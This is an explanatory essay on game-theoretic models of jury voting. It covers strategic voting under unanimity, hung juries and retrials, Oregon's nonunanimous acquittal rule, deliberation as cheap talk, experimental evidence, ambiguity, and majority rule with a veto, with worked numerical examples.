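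Suppose signals are right 80% of the time for guilty defendants and 70% of the time for innocent ones. A unanimous jury of twelve then hangs 93.1% of the time if the defendant is guilty and 98.6% of the time if he is innocent. Each mistrial therefore lowers the odds of guilt by about 6%. After enough mistrials, a juror would vote not guilty even with a guilty signal.

This objection is weaker in practice than in theory. The proof depends on what jurors would do after an arbitrarily long run of mistrials, but in this example four mistrials lower the odds of guilt only from 1:1 to about 0.8:1. Few prosecutors would retry a case enough times for the problem to appear.

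A hung first trial would matter much more to jurors in the retrial if they knew how the earlier votes had split. Kojima and Takagi find that informative voting then fails, however accurate the signals are. With p = 0.8, an earlier split of eleven to one for conviction would make the odds of guilt about a million to one, so a new juror would vote to convict even if her own signal pointed to innocence. Povilonis describes a rule that offers some protection by barring federal judges from asking a deadlocked jury how its votes are divided.

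### Why the order of voting can matter again

Dekel and Piccione's theorem about unanimity doesn't cover juries that can hang. In the jury of three, for example, the order of voting can then change how people vote. Suppose the jurors vote in turn, retrials are free, and the third juror has a guilty signal after seeing two guilty votes. If everyone votes informatively, there is a 1.5% chance that the defendant is innocent. Convicting him has an expected loss of 0.0092, compared with 0.0062 for forcing a retrial. The retrial is as likely as a conviction to be wrong, but the error would nearly always be acquitting a guilty defendant, which she considers less serious than convicting an innocent one. She therefore votes not guilty, so informative voting is no longer an equilibrium.

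In a simultaneous ballot, the juror must also allow for the possibility that the other two voted not guilty. A not guilty vote from her would then acquit 16 guilty defendants in every 1,000 trials, which is enough to make her vote guilty. With even prior odds and free retrials, the two procedures differ in the same way for any jury size and any threshold between one half and p.

A small loss to jurors from each retrial can remove this difference. If that loss is more than about 0.3% of the loss from a false conviction, the third juror prefers to convict. As long as it also stays moderate, all three jurors go back to voting informatively. A small loss from retrials can therefore make a roll call more informative, though it also weakens the case for unanimity as the best rule.

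### How often juries hang

Real juries hang far less often than Coughlan's equilibrium predicts. The National Center for State Courts collected data on felony cases in 30 courts from 1996 to 1998. In *A Profile of Hung Juries*, it reports that 71% of jury trials ended in conviction, 19% in acquittal, 6% in a hung jury and 4% in another kind of mistrial. Povilonis gives hung-jury rates of 1.2% to 2% for federal trials from 1980 to 1997.

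If twelve jurors voted independently on their own signals, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time for only 6% of juries to hang. More plausibly, few juries hang because jurors hear much of the same evidence and talk before they vote. Coughlan models this communication separately, with a straw poll. The low rate of hung juries therefore doesn't show that jurors are extremely accurate, or whether they vote strategically.

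Hung jury rates also vary widely from place to place. *Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002), the center's full report, describes an earlier study of California's ten largest counties, where 12.2% of juries hung from 1971 to 1973. County averages ranged from about 5% to 21%. Part of the variation arises because some courts count a jury as hung if it disagrees on any charge, and others only if it disagrees on all of them. No comparable national study has replaced the 2002 report, and Povilonis notes that the newest research on hung juries is more than twenty years old.

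Requiring unanimity makes hung juries somewhat more common. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that 5.6% of juries hung in places that required unanimity and 3.1% in places that accepted majority verdicts. Legislatures can therefore reduce retrials by adopting a less strict voting rule. Neilson and Winter (2005) consider retrials and nonunanimous verdicts together in *The Elimination of Hung Juries*.

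Many cases are not tried again after a hung jury. In the 1975 report on the California counties, prosecutors or judges dismissed 26% of these cases, 41% ended in a plea agreement and a third went to trial again. In the later national data, as Povilonis reports them, 21.6% ended in dismissal and about 31% in a guilty plea. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues say that retrials tend to end much as first trials do. If all the remaining cases in the national data were retried and 71% of those ended in conviction, almost two thirds of hung-jury cases would end in conviction, counting guilty pleas.

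The basic model therefore fits only the cases that end in dismissal, about one in five. Coughlan's model fits those that go to retrial, at most about half. Neither model includes guilty pleas, and the available figures don't show how many people who pleaded guilty were innocent.

### When ten votes are enough to acquit

Neither model fits Oregon's rule, which requires all twelve votes to convict but ten to acquit, so a jury hangs only if between three and eleven jurors vote guilty. Until 2020, ten votes were enough for either verdict. That year, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Ramos v. Louisiana* that convictions must be unanimous, and in 2021 Oregon's supreme court ruled that the state could keep its ten-vote rule for acquittals.

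Povilonis wants other states to follow Oregon. He argues that requiring unanimity to convict reinforces the prosecution's duty to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but that a defendant has nothing to prove, and an acquittal means only that the prosecution failed. If acquittals must also be unanimous, prosecutors who persuade just one juror can retry the case, with the advantage of having seen the defense's case. The defendant has to pay for another trial and may wait for it in jail.

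Povilonis's most striking example is Curtis Flowers, whom a Mississippi prosecutor tried six times for the same four murders. Flowers spent about two decades in prison. The case shows how much repeated trials can harm a defendant, but it is weak support for this particular reform because only two of the six trials ended in hung juries, and Povilonis doesn't give their vote counts. The other four ended in convictions that courts later overturned.

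Some objections concern which jurors could be outvoted. An Oregon judge imagined a white police officer on trial for killing an unarmed Black person, with ten white jurors voting to acquit over the votes of two Black jurors. Povilonis answers that the unanimity rule in other states permits something worse and more likely, in which a single prejudiced white juror blocks the acquittal of a Black defendant whom the other eleven would free. His example shows that a unanimity rule can harm minority defendants too, but he has no data on how often either situation occurs.

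Critics may also fear that ten jurors would stop listening to the other two. Povilonis suggests that a state could require a minimum period of deliberation before accepting a nonunanimous acquittal. He responds to the objection that more guilty people would go free by arguing that a unanimous jury must also acquit if all twelve jurors think the defendant is probably guilty but none is sure enough to convict.

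George Thomas and Barry Pollack had earlier gone further in arguing for nonunanimous acquittals, claiming that the Constitution's ban on trying someone twice for the same offense already forbids a retrial after eleven jurors vote to acquit. Krauss objected that they had neglected what those who wrote and ratified the Sixth Amendment intended. Povilonis avoids that dispute by asking states to change their own laws.

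The reform would probably prevent few mistrials. Povilonis cites Kalven and Zeisel's finding that 42% of hung juries had only one or two holdouts. But Hannaford-Agor and colleagues report from the same research that the majority favored conviction in 63% of hung juries and acquittal in only 24%. If one or two holdouts were as common when the majority favored acquittal as when it favored conviction, Oregon's rule would turn about a tenth of hung juries into acquittals.

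This rule is meant to favor defendants but, as in the basic model, it could also make strategic jurors more willing to vote guilty. Suppose that p = 0.8 and q = 0.7, prior odds are even, and retrials are free. A juror with an innocent signal knows that an acquittal is now easy to reach and final, while a retrial will almost never convict an innocent person. In a symmetric equilibrium, she therefore votes guilty about 10% of the time to avoid freeing a guilty defendant. The false conviction rate is then about 1 in 1.3 million, compared with 1 in 17 million when both verdicts must be unanimous.

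But an innocent defendant would now face an average of about three trials instead of fifteen. If he has a 1% chance of pleading guilty after each mistrial and jurors' votes don't change, his risk of conviction is about 2% under Oregon's rule and 12% when acquittal must be unanimous. In this example, guilty pleas between trials affect the risk far more than strategic voting does.

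## Deliberation before the vote

Jurors talk before they vote, but the basic model leaves this out. A juror who is a nurse can tell the others what she made of the medical testimony, and an accountant can explain the bank records. If jurors shared all their information this way, none of them would have to infer what the others know from their all voting guilty. The omission of deliberation is the most common objection to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result, and its strength depends on whether jurors have good reason to be honest with one another.

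### Coughlan's straw poll

Coughlan models deliberation as a secret straw poll. The jurors learn the totals before they cast their real votes. Game theorists call this kind of communication cheap talk, because nobody can check what a juror says and there is no penalty for lying.

With twelve jurors, p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, seven guilty signals justify a conviction. Suppose all the jurors reveal their signals in the straw poll, then all vote guilty if it shows at least seven guilty votes. A juror's straw vote makes a difference only if exactly six of the other eleven straw votes are guilty. Under a seven-vote rule, her real vote would matter in the same case, and here too she does best to follow her signal. If her signal is innocent, she could lie and get the others to vote guilty, but she would then have to block the conviction herself, so she gains nothing by lying. In the final vote, all twelve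 have the same evidence and the same threshold, so none has a reason to vote differently from the others.

This unanimous jury convicts 0.39% of innocent defendants and acquits 1.9% of guilty ones, compared with 0.69% and 65.5% in the symmetric equilibrium without talk. Coughlan concludes that unanimity performs better than any other rule when jurors communicate. If the jurors share a threshold, however, it does only as well as the other rules. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) observe in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* that talk among people who agree improves their decision under any voting rule, since they all end up voting the same way.

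The jurors' thresholds don't have to be identical. They only need to require the same number of guilty signals, m, which means that every threshold lies in the range

β(m − 1, n) < q < β(m, n),

where β is the probability of guilt given that number of guilty signals. With twelve jurors and p = 0.8, seven signals are the right number for any threshold between 50% and 94%, so a juror at 0.6 and a juror at 0.9 would never disagree after pooling their evidence. Weaker evidence makes the ranges narrower. If p is 0.6, the juror at 0.6 still requires seven guilty signals but the juror at 0.9 requires nine, and they disagree whenever there are seven or eight.

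There is also another equilibrium besides honesty. If jurors expect the straw poll to be meaningless, none of them has a reason to reveal anything in it, and the jury votes as if it had never talked. That expectation seems odd for people with a common goal, but it is consistent with the model.

### Hiding an innocent signal

Jurors stop reporting their signals honestly once they know that their standards differ enough for the same signals to lead them to different verdicts. Suppose that p is 0.8 and that two of three jurors have thresholds of 0.9, while the third has a threshold of 0.7. Three guilty signals make guilt 98% likely, so all three jurors would want to convict. Two guilty signals and one innocent signal make it 80% likely, so only the third juror would.

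If the third juror has an innocent signal, her straw vote matters only when both cautious jurors have guilty signals. In that case she wants a conviction, and reporting her signal truthfully would prevent it, so she says guilty. The cautious jurors can work out that she will say guilty whatever her signal is, so they ignore her straw vote. Their own two guilty signals then make guilt 94% likely, and the jury convicts.

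If all the jurors spoke honestly, this jury would convict 0.8% of innocent defendants and acquit 48.8% of guilty ones. Instead it convicts 4% of innocent defendants and acquits 36% of guilty ones. The extra false convictions come from trials in which her innocent signal would have changed the cautious jurors' minds if she had reported it honestly.

Coughlan proved that full honesty fails in this way under any voting rule if jurors know one another's standards and those standards sometimes lead to different verdicts. The result depends on the kind of evidence jurors have. In *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) change the model to capture how consistent the information is, and find that committee members with differing standards can then pool all their information.

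### When jurors are unsure of each other's standards

Real jurors rarely know how much proof the others require. Austen-Smith and Feddersen show that this uncertainty can make honest talk possible under majority rule, but not under unanimity.

In their example, three jurors each know their own standard but not the others'. A cautious juror convicts only if all three signals are guilty, and a less cautious one convicts if at least one is. Let c be the chance that any given juror is cautious. Consider a less cautious juror with an innocent signal, under majority rule, when the other two are honest. If they are both cautious and both have guilty signals, she can get the conviction she wants by lying. But if they are both less cautious and both have innocent signals, her lie would persuade them to convict a defendant whom all three would acquit if they knew the truth, and they would outvote her.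 She tells the truth if the second danger is at least as likely as the first opportunity:

((1 − c)/c)² ≥ p(1 − p) / [p³ + (1 − p)³].

With p = 0.8, this holds if c is at most 64%. A cautious juror with a guilty signal faces the opposite choice and is honest if c is at least 36%, so everyone tells the truth when c is between 36% and 64%. With p = 0.6, the range is only 48% to 52%, so better evidence widens the range considerably. A juror with good evidence expects the others to have seen much the same thing, so she worries more about misleading people who would have agreed with her.

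Under unanimity, lying no longer carries this danger. If the less cautious juror lies and then learns that the other two have innocent signals, she votes not guilty and the defendant is acquitted. She always lies because lying can only help her.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that this extends to juries of any size. They assume that every combination of standards and signals is possible, that some evidence would persuade everyone to convict, and that jurors agree on which signals point more strongly toward guilt. Under unanimity, complete honesty is an equilibrium only if everyone knows that fully informed jurors would never disagree. If complete honesty is an equilibrium under unanimity, it is also an equilibrium under every other voting rule.

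This conflicts with the common belief that requiring unanimity gives people the strongest reason to share what they know. It is also a reason against asking jurors to declare their leanings at the start, because under majority rule jurors' honesty depends on not knowing one another's leanings.

The theorem is about complete honesty, though, so we can infer little from it about how much a unanimous jury loses when jurors are not completely honest. In the earlier jury of twelve, with p = 0.8 and thresholds of 0.9, suppose there is a 1% chance that one of the others is so cautious that she requires eight guilty signals. Complete honesty is no longer an equilibrium, because a juror with an innocent signal might get a conviction past the cautious juror by lying. But her lie helps only if that juror exists and exactly seven of the other eleven signals are guilty, so its expected value to her is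 about a hundred-thousandth of the loss from a false conviction. Even a slight dislike of lying would be enough to make her tell the truth. People can also share some information without being completely honest. *Communication and Voting With Double-Sided Information*, by Doraszelski, Gerardi and Squintani, studies two people who must both agree and who don't know each other's preferences, and finds that they share part of what they know and are better off as a result.

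The argument also treats a split vote as an acquittal. Where acquittals must be unanimous too, a juror who has misled the others can hang the jury by changing her vote, but she can't free the defendant. In the three-person example, her lie could turn a certain acquittal into a mistrial, so lying does carry a risk under unanimity.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that deliberation is "cheap talk", meaning that jurors can claim anything and the others can't verify it. Austen-Smith and Feddersen accept that people can verify some claims in a debate, and jurors often can, by looking at an exhibit again or asking to hear testimony read back. Suppose a juror can keep quiet about a piece of evidence but can't invent one. A less cautious juror with an innocent signal then has no evidence of guilt to show the others, and they can take her silence as a sign of innocence. A cautious juror can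 safely share evidence of guilt under unanimity, because she can still block a conviction. Under majority rule she might hide it, for fear that the others would convict over her objection. Unanimity therefore encourages more openness than majority rule when evidence is of this kind. A juror's impression that a witness was lying is harder to verify, so real deliberation probably includes both verifiable evidence and cheap talk.

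### What free discussion makes possible

Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, allow any number of rounds of discussion, with private or public messages, rather than a single straw poll. They compare voting rules by the outcomes that some discussion could produce in equilibrium, where an outcome gives the chance of conviction for every combination of signals and preferences the jurors might have. They prove that in a jury of n, all rules requiring between 2 and n − 1 guilty votes have the same set of possible outcomes. Unanimity allows only outcomes in this set, and may not allow all of them.

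The proof first supposes that jurors tell a neutral mediator what they know. The mediator picks the verdict that the original discussion would have reached and advises everyone to vote for it. If the rule requires, say, eight votes out of twelve, a juror can't change the verdict by ignoring this advice when the other eleven follow it. She can affect the verdict only through what she tells the mediator, so her incentive to tell the truth doesn't depend on how many votes the law requires. An outcome that is possible with an eight-vote rule is therefore also possible with a seven-vote or an eleven-vote rule. Gerardi and Yariv then show that one round of public announcements can replace the mediator.

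In one example, four jurors have signals that are right 75% of the time. Two jurors are willing to convict if guilt is at least 40% likely, and the other two require 60%. The fourth juror is one of the stricter two. The plan is to convict if at least two of the first three jurors have guilty signals. Without talk, this is an equilibrium if two votes are enough to convict, with the fourth juror always voting not guilty. If three votes are needed, the fourth would always have to vote guilty. She won't do so with an innocent signal, because her vote would then decide the outcome only when the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty. With talk, all four vote the same way, and the plan works under the three-vote rule too.

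Under unanimity, any juror can still block a conviction after the discussion ends. An outcome is possible only if each juror, whatever her signal, is willing to go along with a decision to convict:

Pr(guilty | her signal, and the jury has decided to convict) ≥ her threshold.

Suppose p is 0.8, two jurors have thresholds of 0.7, and a third has a threshold of 0.9. If two votes are enough to convict, the jury can plan to convict whenever the two less cautious jurors both have guilty signals. Under unanimity the third juror would block some of these convictions, because when her signal is innocent she puts the probability of guilt at only 80%.

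This condition gives the traditional argument for unanimity some support even when jurors deliberate. If one juror has a threshold of 0.9, averaging the condition over her signals implies that no more than 10% of the people the jury convicts are innocent, however the jurors talk to each other. Other voting rules don't guarantee this, because the majority can outvote her. The guarantee doesn't cover the false conviction rate, and it depends on jurors judging the strength of the evidence correctly.

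Two rules may have the same possible outcomes and still lead juries to behave differently. Some of the equilibria are also strange. In an example from Gerardi and Yariv, twelve jurors have no private information, and nine want to acquit while three want to convict. Under any rule requiring from two to eleven votes to convict, it is an equilibrium for all twelve to vote guilty, because no single juror could change the verdict. If jurors never vote for a verdict they are sure to dislike, these rules no longer have the same possible outcomes, and the defendant is acquitted under any rule requiring at least four votes to convict. Gerardi and Yariv restore the equivalence by assuming that the others' evidence could always change a juror's mind in either direction and that her own evidence sometimes matters. They compare this with voir dire, the questioning of prospective jurors in American courts,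 which is meant to remove people who have already decided.

### Deliberation in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the straw poll in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They put volunteers in groups of three or six, required either a majority or a unanimous vote for the equivalent of a conviction, and had some groups hold a straw poll first. According to Gerardi and Yariv, players tended to reveal their private information in the poll, but less fully than Coughlan's theory predicts.

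Even a little dishonesty could increase false convictions if nobody allowed for it. Suppose that in the jury of twelve with p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, jurors report one innocent signal in ten as guilty and everyone then follows the poll. The false conviction rate rises from 0.39% to 2.7%. This is a pessimistic case, since a juror who remembered her own false report could still refuse to convict.

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, let people talk more freely. They compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity in groups with shared interests and in groups with conflicting ones. When members couldn't communicate, the rules led to clearly different results, in the directions theory predicts. When they could, the differences shrank and decisions improved in every type of group. People mostly sent messages to the whole group rather than to selected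 members.

These results fit Gerardi and Yariv's theorem for the two majority rules. The theorem would have allowed groups under the unanimity rule to behave differently, but they did not. The results also suggest that the temptation to hide evidence is weaker in practice than in Austen-Smith and Feddersen's model. Le Quement and Marcin (2020) offer one explanation in *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*. They studied committees whose members had different preferences and asked whether concern for others or limits on reasoning affected what members told each other. Their results fit a model in which some people think strategically and others are naive.

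But laboratory players have a simple fact to share, such as the color of a ball, and can state it in a word. A juror may not know which of her impressions the others lack, or be able to explain why she distrusted a witness. The experiments therefore show that people are fairly willing to share evidence, but are a weaker guide to whether jurors succeed in doing so.

### What stays private in the jury room

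If nine jurors in the same jury of twelve reveal their signals and the other three say nothing and go along with what they hear, the jury convicts 0.31% of innocent defendants and acquits 8.6% of guilty ones. If only five reveal their signals, the figures are 0.67% and 26.3%. Even with only five jurors contributing, discussion prevents most of the false acquittals that a silent unanimous jury would make, but it barely reduces false convictions.

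Researchers studying deliberation have mostly had to rely on what jurors remember. For *Debate Over Jury Performance*, Selvin and Picus (1987) interviewed jurors from a 1984 Texas trial in which four plaintiffs sued ten asbestos manufacturers. The jury reached its decision with little difficulty because most members had made up their minds before deliberations began. Deliberating also didn't correct some of their mistakes. Jurors misapplied evidence, had trouble remembering the judge's instructions, and awarded money for expenses they weren't supposed to consider.

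If jurors usually decide beforehand, deliberation may do little more than reveal which side is ahead. But the interviews covered only one civil jury and didn't measure how much evidence each juror had kept to herself. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* warns that even sincere jurors are likely to reconstruct events imperfectly in such interviews. A juror may misremember her first impression after a discussion has changed it. Reports are more believable when jurors give them soon after the trial, or when most members of the same jury agree on what happened.

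Larger surveys suggest that deliberation changes many minds. *Sequential Deliberation* (Lizzeri and Yariv, 2010) summarizes a survey of 1,385 jurors from 172 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors could discuss the case during the trial. More than 40% said they changed their minds during the final deliberations, and more than 20% during earlier discussions. In a separate survey of jurors from felony trials in four large urban courts, 89 juries began with a strong majority for guilt, and 77 of them convicted. Another 71 began with a strong majority for innocence, and 67 of them acquitted. Closely divided juries were less predictable. Lizzeri and Yariv caution that the starting majorities may be overstated, because some juries had talked for a while before their first vote.

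Jurors may change their minds even if nobody reveals private evidence. Lizzeri and Yariv build a model in which jurors have none. They compare the trial to a lecture and the jury to a study group going over its notes. As the jurors talk, they all gradually learn the same things about what the evidence means. Each round of discussion takes time, and the jurors vote on whether to continue. If the delay bothers them little enough, they keep talking until they agree, and the number of votes required for a verdict makes no difference. In some cases where it does make a difference, unanimity leads to better-informed verdicts than majority rule, because the jurors who are hardest to persuade keep the discussion going. This is the reverse of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result.

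Real juries tend to end in agreement even when the law doesn't require it. Baldwin and McConville studied 326 cases in Birmingham, England, from 1975 and 1976, when courts accepted majority verdicts, and found that only 15 juries had relied on one. Both Gerardi and Yariv's theory and Lizzeri and Yariv's would predict this, but it would also happen if jurors who knew they had lost simply gave in. Lizzeri and Yariv point out that an outvoted juror can join the majority to escape social pressure without affecting the defendant.

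There is some evidence that jurors hide their doubts. According to *Criminal jury verdicts aren't really unanimous* (2013), Waters and Hans found that juries which took secret ballots were more likely to include dissenters. The article suggests that three or four jurors may share a doubt without finding out, because each is unwilling to be the only one to raise a hand. A secret ballot would show them that others have the same doubt. Juries that are already divided may also be more likely to choose a secret ballot, so the ballot may not be what brings the dissent out. If it is, the way a jury takes its first vote matters a great deal. Coughlan's straw poll is secret, and with a show of hands, jurors might not reveal the innocent signals that his jurors do.

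## When jurors' evidence or standards differ from the basic model

In the basic model, a juror's strongest evidence of innocence is one ordinary innocent signal, and a strategic juror may disregard it when eleven others vote guilty. Real jurors sometimes have much better evidence. A juror might notice that the time printed on a receipt puts the defendant in another city during the crime. If she is certain of this, no number of guilty votes will change her mind, and under unanimity her vote alone acquits him.

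### Conclusive evidence of innocence

Suppose each juror has some chance of noticing such proof if the defendant is innocent, and no chance if he is guilty. Jurors who don't notice it receive ordinary signals that are right 80% of the time. The table shows the symmetric equilibrium for twelve jurors with even prior odds and a threshold of 0.9.

| Chance that each juror notices proof | False conviction rate | False acquittal rate |
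|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69% | 65.5% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 52% |
| 30% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.02% | 0% |

The possibility of proof makes the jury much more accurate overall, but a small chance of it makes an innocent defendant more likely to be convicted. Jurors without proof count on the others to have noticed any that exists, so they vote guilty more readily. When the chance is 30%, jurors without proof always vote guilty, so the jury convicts an innocent defendant whenever all twelve miss the proof.

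A larger jury is more likely to include someone who notices proof of innocence. With 100 jurors, each with a 10% chance of noticing it, the false conviction rate is about 1 in 38,000, compared with 0.82% if there is never any proof. This improvement depends on jurors noticing the proof independently. If half of all innocent defendants instead have proof so plain that every juror sees it, those defendants all go free. In the other trials, the lack of proof raises the odds of guilt to two to one, so jurors with innocent signals vote guilty more often. The overall false conviction rate for a jury of twelve is then 0.88%, higher than if no such proof existed. Venturini (2015), in *Strategic Voting with Almost Perfect Signals*, works out the symmetric equilibria of a model in which incontrovertible evidence makes jurors' signals depend on one another.

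Evidence of innocence can also help without being conclusive. Duggan and Martinelli, and later Adam Meirowitz, let signals vary continuously in strength. As a unanimous jury grows, jurors become so ready to vote guilty that only those with the strongest evidence of innocence vote not guilty. Let L be the number of times likelier that strongest evidence is when the defendant is innocent than when he is guilty. With even prior odds, the error rates of a very large jury approach

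false conviction rate = [(1 − q)/(qL)]^(L/(L − 1)),

false acquittal rate = 1 − [(1 − q)/(qL)]^(1/(L − 1)).

In the basic model, L is p/(1 − p), which gives the limits stated earlier. For a threshold of 0.9, the limits change with L as follows:

| Strongest evidence of innocence (L) | False conviction rate | False acquittal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.84% | 70% |
| 10 | 0.67% | 39% |
| 100 | 0.10% | 6.6% |
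| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.9% |

As the jury grows, both errors vanish if L has no upper limit, and both persist if it has one. In the 1998 version of their paper, Duggan and Martinelli call unanimity's failure in large juries fully general, but their theorem assumes such a limit. *When Consensus Acquits* reports that the version they published in 2001 shows that the outcome depends on whether the limit exists.

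Strong evidence of guilt doesn't have the same effect. In one of Duggan and Martinelli's examples, evidence of guilt can be arbitrarily strong, but evidence of innocence has limited strength. The formulas above then give the exact error rates for a jury of any size. If the limit is four and the threshold is 0.9, a unanimous jury of twelve convicts 0.84% of innocent defendants and acquits 70% of guilty ones, the same rates as one juror deciding alone.

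Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, show that when evidence varies in strength, voters need more confidence to vote against a proposal under a unanimity rule than under majority rule. A not guilty vote is therefore more likely to be right under unanimity.

### Jurors who can't put a number on guilt

The basic model assumes that jurors agree on the prior probability that the defendant is guilty. In *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, jurors know only that this probability lies in a range. Each juror updates every probability in the range on her signal, then chooses the vote with the best worst-case expected result.

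Suppose the prior probability of guilt could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, with twelve jurors, p = 0.8 and q = 0.9. The false conviction rate under unanimity rises from 0.69% to 1.2%. Jurors in this equilibrium lose much more from acquitting the guilty than from convicting the innocent, so their worst case is a prior of 60%, and they vote as if that were the true value.

A very wide range of priors can make the verdict worthless. If the prior probability of guilt could be anywhere from 20% to 98%, a juror with an innocent signal puts guilt between 6% and 92%, and one with a guilty signal puts it between 50% and 99.5%. Both ranges include the threshold q = 90%, so she can't decide how to vote from either signal. She hedges by voting at random, with a chance of voting guilty that gives her the same expected payoff whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. The only symmetric equilibrium, apart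 from the one in which everyone votes to acquit, has every juror voting guilty 83% of the time, whatever her signal. The jury then convicts 10% of defendants, whether they are innocent or guilty. In equilibria of this kind, the chance of conviction is 1 − q, however many jurors there are.

These jurors would make fewer errors of both kinds if they voted as in the basic model's symmetric equilibrium, convicting 0.69% of innocent defendants and 34.5% of guilty ones. But that isn't an equilibrium here, because a juror who expected the others to vote that way would want to vote differently. Fabrizi, Lippert and colleagues (2024), in *Unanimity under Ambiguity*, prove that there are many games like this one, where both error rates could be lower than in any symmetric equilibrium that can produce a conviction. This can't happen when jurors agree on a single prior probability, because the best symmetric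 way of voting is then an equilibrium, by McLennan's theorem.

The worst outcomes occur only when there is a lot of uncertainty. If the range is narrow enough that every probability of guilt after a guilty signal is higher than every one after an innocent signal, no other symmetric way of voting reduces both errors. Jurors who had heard the evidence also seem unlikely to ignore it and vote at random. The result for large juries holds whether the range is wide or narrow. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* proves that the false conviction rate under unanimity stays above zero as the jury grows, in any symmetric equilibrium that can produce a conviction.

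Fabrizi and colleagues report from a companion paper that uncertainty about the signals' reliability generally lowers the false conviction rate. Uncertainty about the prior has the opposite effect. When jurors are unsure how reliable signals are, they vote as if reliability were the lowest they think possible, so they infer less from the others' guilty votes. If jurors know only that signals are right between 70% and 90% of the time, and the true figure is 80%, a jury of twelve under the unanimity rule convicts 0.18% of innocent defendants and acquits 73% of guilty ones.

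### One juror with a higher standard

Jurors may also disagree about how much proof a conviction needs, and one more cautious juror can make false convictions more likely. If one juror's threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.95 while the other eleven stay at 0.9, the false conviction rate rises from 0.69% to 0.89% in an equilibrium where those eleven use the same strategy. The cautious juror follows her signal, so her guilty vote is strong evidence of guilt. The others rely on it, and when their own signals point to innocence, they vote guilty 69% of the time instead of 58%. If all twelve had a threshold of 0.95, the false conviction rate would fall to 0.26%.

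Feddersen and Pesendorfer's first proposition gives the minimum, explained earlier, for the share of convicted defendants who are innocent. That minimum depends on the threshold of a juror who at least sometimes votes not guilty on an innocent signal.

When thresholds differ, we can't tell in advance which juror this is. If her threshold is 0.9, at least 1 in 145 convicted defendants is innocent. If she is the cautious juror, we know only that at least 1 in 305 is. A minimum that holds in every equilibrium must therefore use the most demanding juror's threshold. One juror who required 99% certainty would lower the minimum to about 1 in 1,600. The false conviction rate can still rise when the minimum falls, as it does in the example with the cautious juror.

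### Majority rule with a veto

Under a unanimity rule, a juror can't report evidence of innocence without also blocking the conviction. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) propose majority rule with a veto, under which a proposal passes if a majority supports it and nobody vetoes it. A voter can therefore vote against a proposal and still let the majority decide. They show that such rules are Pareto superior to the usual unanimity rules, making some voters better off and none worse off.

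An earlier version, *Get Rid of Unanimity*, describes a group that wants to change the status quo only if nobody is harmed. Majority rule makes good use of the members' information but lets the majority harm a minority. Unanimity prevents this, but it wastes information because members vote yes against their own evidence. Adding a veto to majority rule lets members who share the same goal vote honestly, and anyone the change would harm can still stop it.

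A jury of twelve might need at least seven guilty votes and no veto to convict. Suppose p = 0.8 and a juror has an innocent signal, while the others vote informatively. Her veto would matter only if at least seven of the other eleven voted guilty. The odds of guilt would then be about 121 to 1, so she would veto only if she required more than 99.2% certainty to convict. If all the jurors have a threshold of 0.9, nobody vetoes. Both error rates are then the same as under a plain seven-vote rule, and well below those in the symmetric equilibrium under unanimity.

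This is a good argument against unanimity for groups whose members bear the consequences of their decisions. Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018) lists NATO, the Council of the European Union on most sensitive topics, and the South American trade bloc Mercosur among the bodies that should consider switching to majority rule with a veto. In another early version, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) suggest that their results could also inform debates about American juries.

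The argument is weaker for juries because the defendant doesn't vote, so a rule that every juror prefers can still be worse for innocent defendants. In the earlier example with signals that are right 60% of the time and a threshold of 0.9, jurors would prefer a nine-vote rule with a veto to unanimity. But nobody would use the veto, and the jury would convict 1.5% of innocent defendants instead of fewer than 0.1%. The rule also has no effect if jurors veto whenever they would vote not guilty under unanimity, since every conviction would then still need all twelve votes.

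### When a unanimous vote is weak evidence

All these comparisons assume that jurors' signals are independent once we know whether the defendant is guilty. If jurors may have copied one another, a split vote can be better evidence of guilt than a unanimous one. Baharad (2026), in *Informative Jury Disagreement*, argues that the stronger a jury's consensus is, the more likely it is that jurors copied one another. Beyond some point, further guilty votes therefore add almost no evidence of guilt. A dissenting vote is evidence of innocence, but it also shows that the jurors didn't copy one another, which makes the guilty votes more credible.

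We can test this on five jurors with p = 0.8 and even prior odds. In one version, there is a 10% chance that the other four copy the first juror, who follows her signal. In another, there is a 10% chance that outside pressure makes all five vote guilty, whatever the evidence. The table gives the odds of guilt after each vote.

| Guilty votes out of five | Independent jurors | 10% chance of copying | 10% chance of outside pressure |
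|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 4 | 64 to 1 | 64 to 1 | 64 to 1 |
| 5 | 1,024 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 3.9 to 1 |

Both kinds of influence make a unanimous vote weaker evidence of guilt than a vote of four to one. At a threshold of 0.9, which requires odds of 9 to 1, a unanimous vote still justifies conviction if jurors may have copied the first juror, who is usually right, but not if they may have given in to outside pressure, which is equally likely to lead to a conviction whether the defendant is guilty or innocent.

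*When Consensus Acquits* gives a general formula for the case of outside pressure. If the chance of it is λ, a unanimous guilty vote from n jurors multiplies the odds of guilt by

[(1 − λ)p^n + λ] / [(1 − λ)(1 − p)^n + λ].

With twelve jurors and p = 0.8, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than an eleven-to-one vote if λ is greater than about 1 in 16 million.

That figure is so small only because twelve independent jurors would rarely agree, even when the defendant is guilty. Jurors who deliberate first agree much more often. Suppose that honest juries, after deliberating, unanimously convict 90% of guilty defendants and 1% of innocent ones. A 1% chance of outside pressure lowers the odds of guilt after a unanimous conviction from 90 to 1 to about 45 to 1. The verdict is still strong evidence of guilt, so the argument against unanimous verdicts is much weaker for juries that deliberate.

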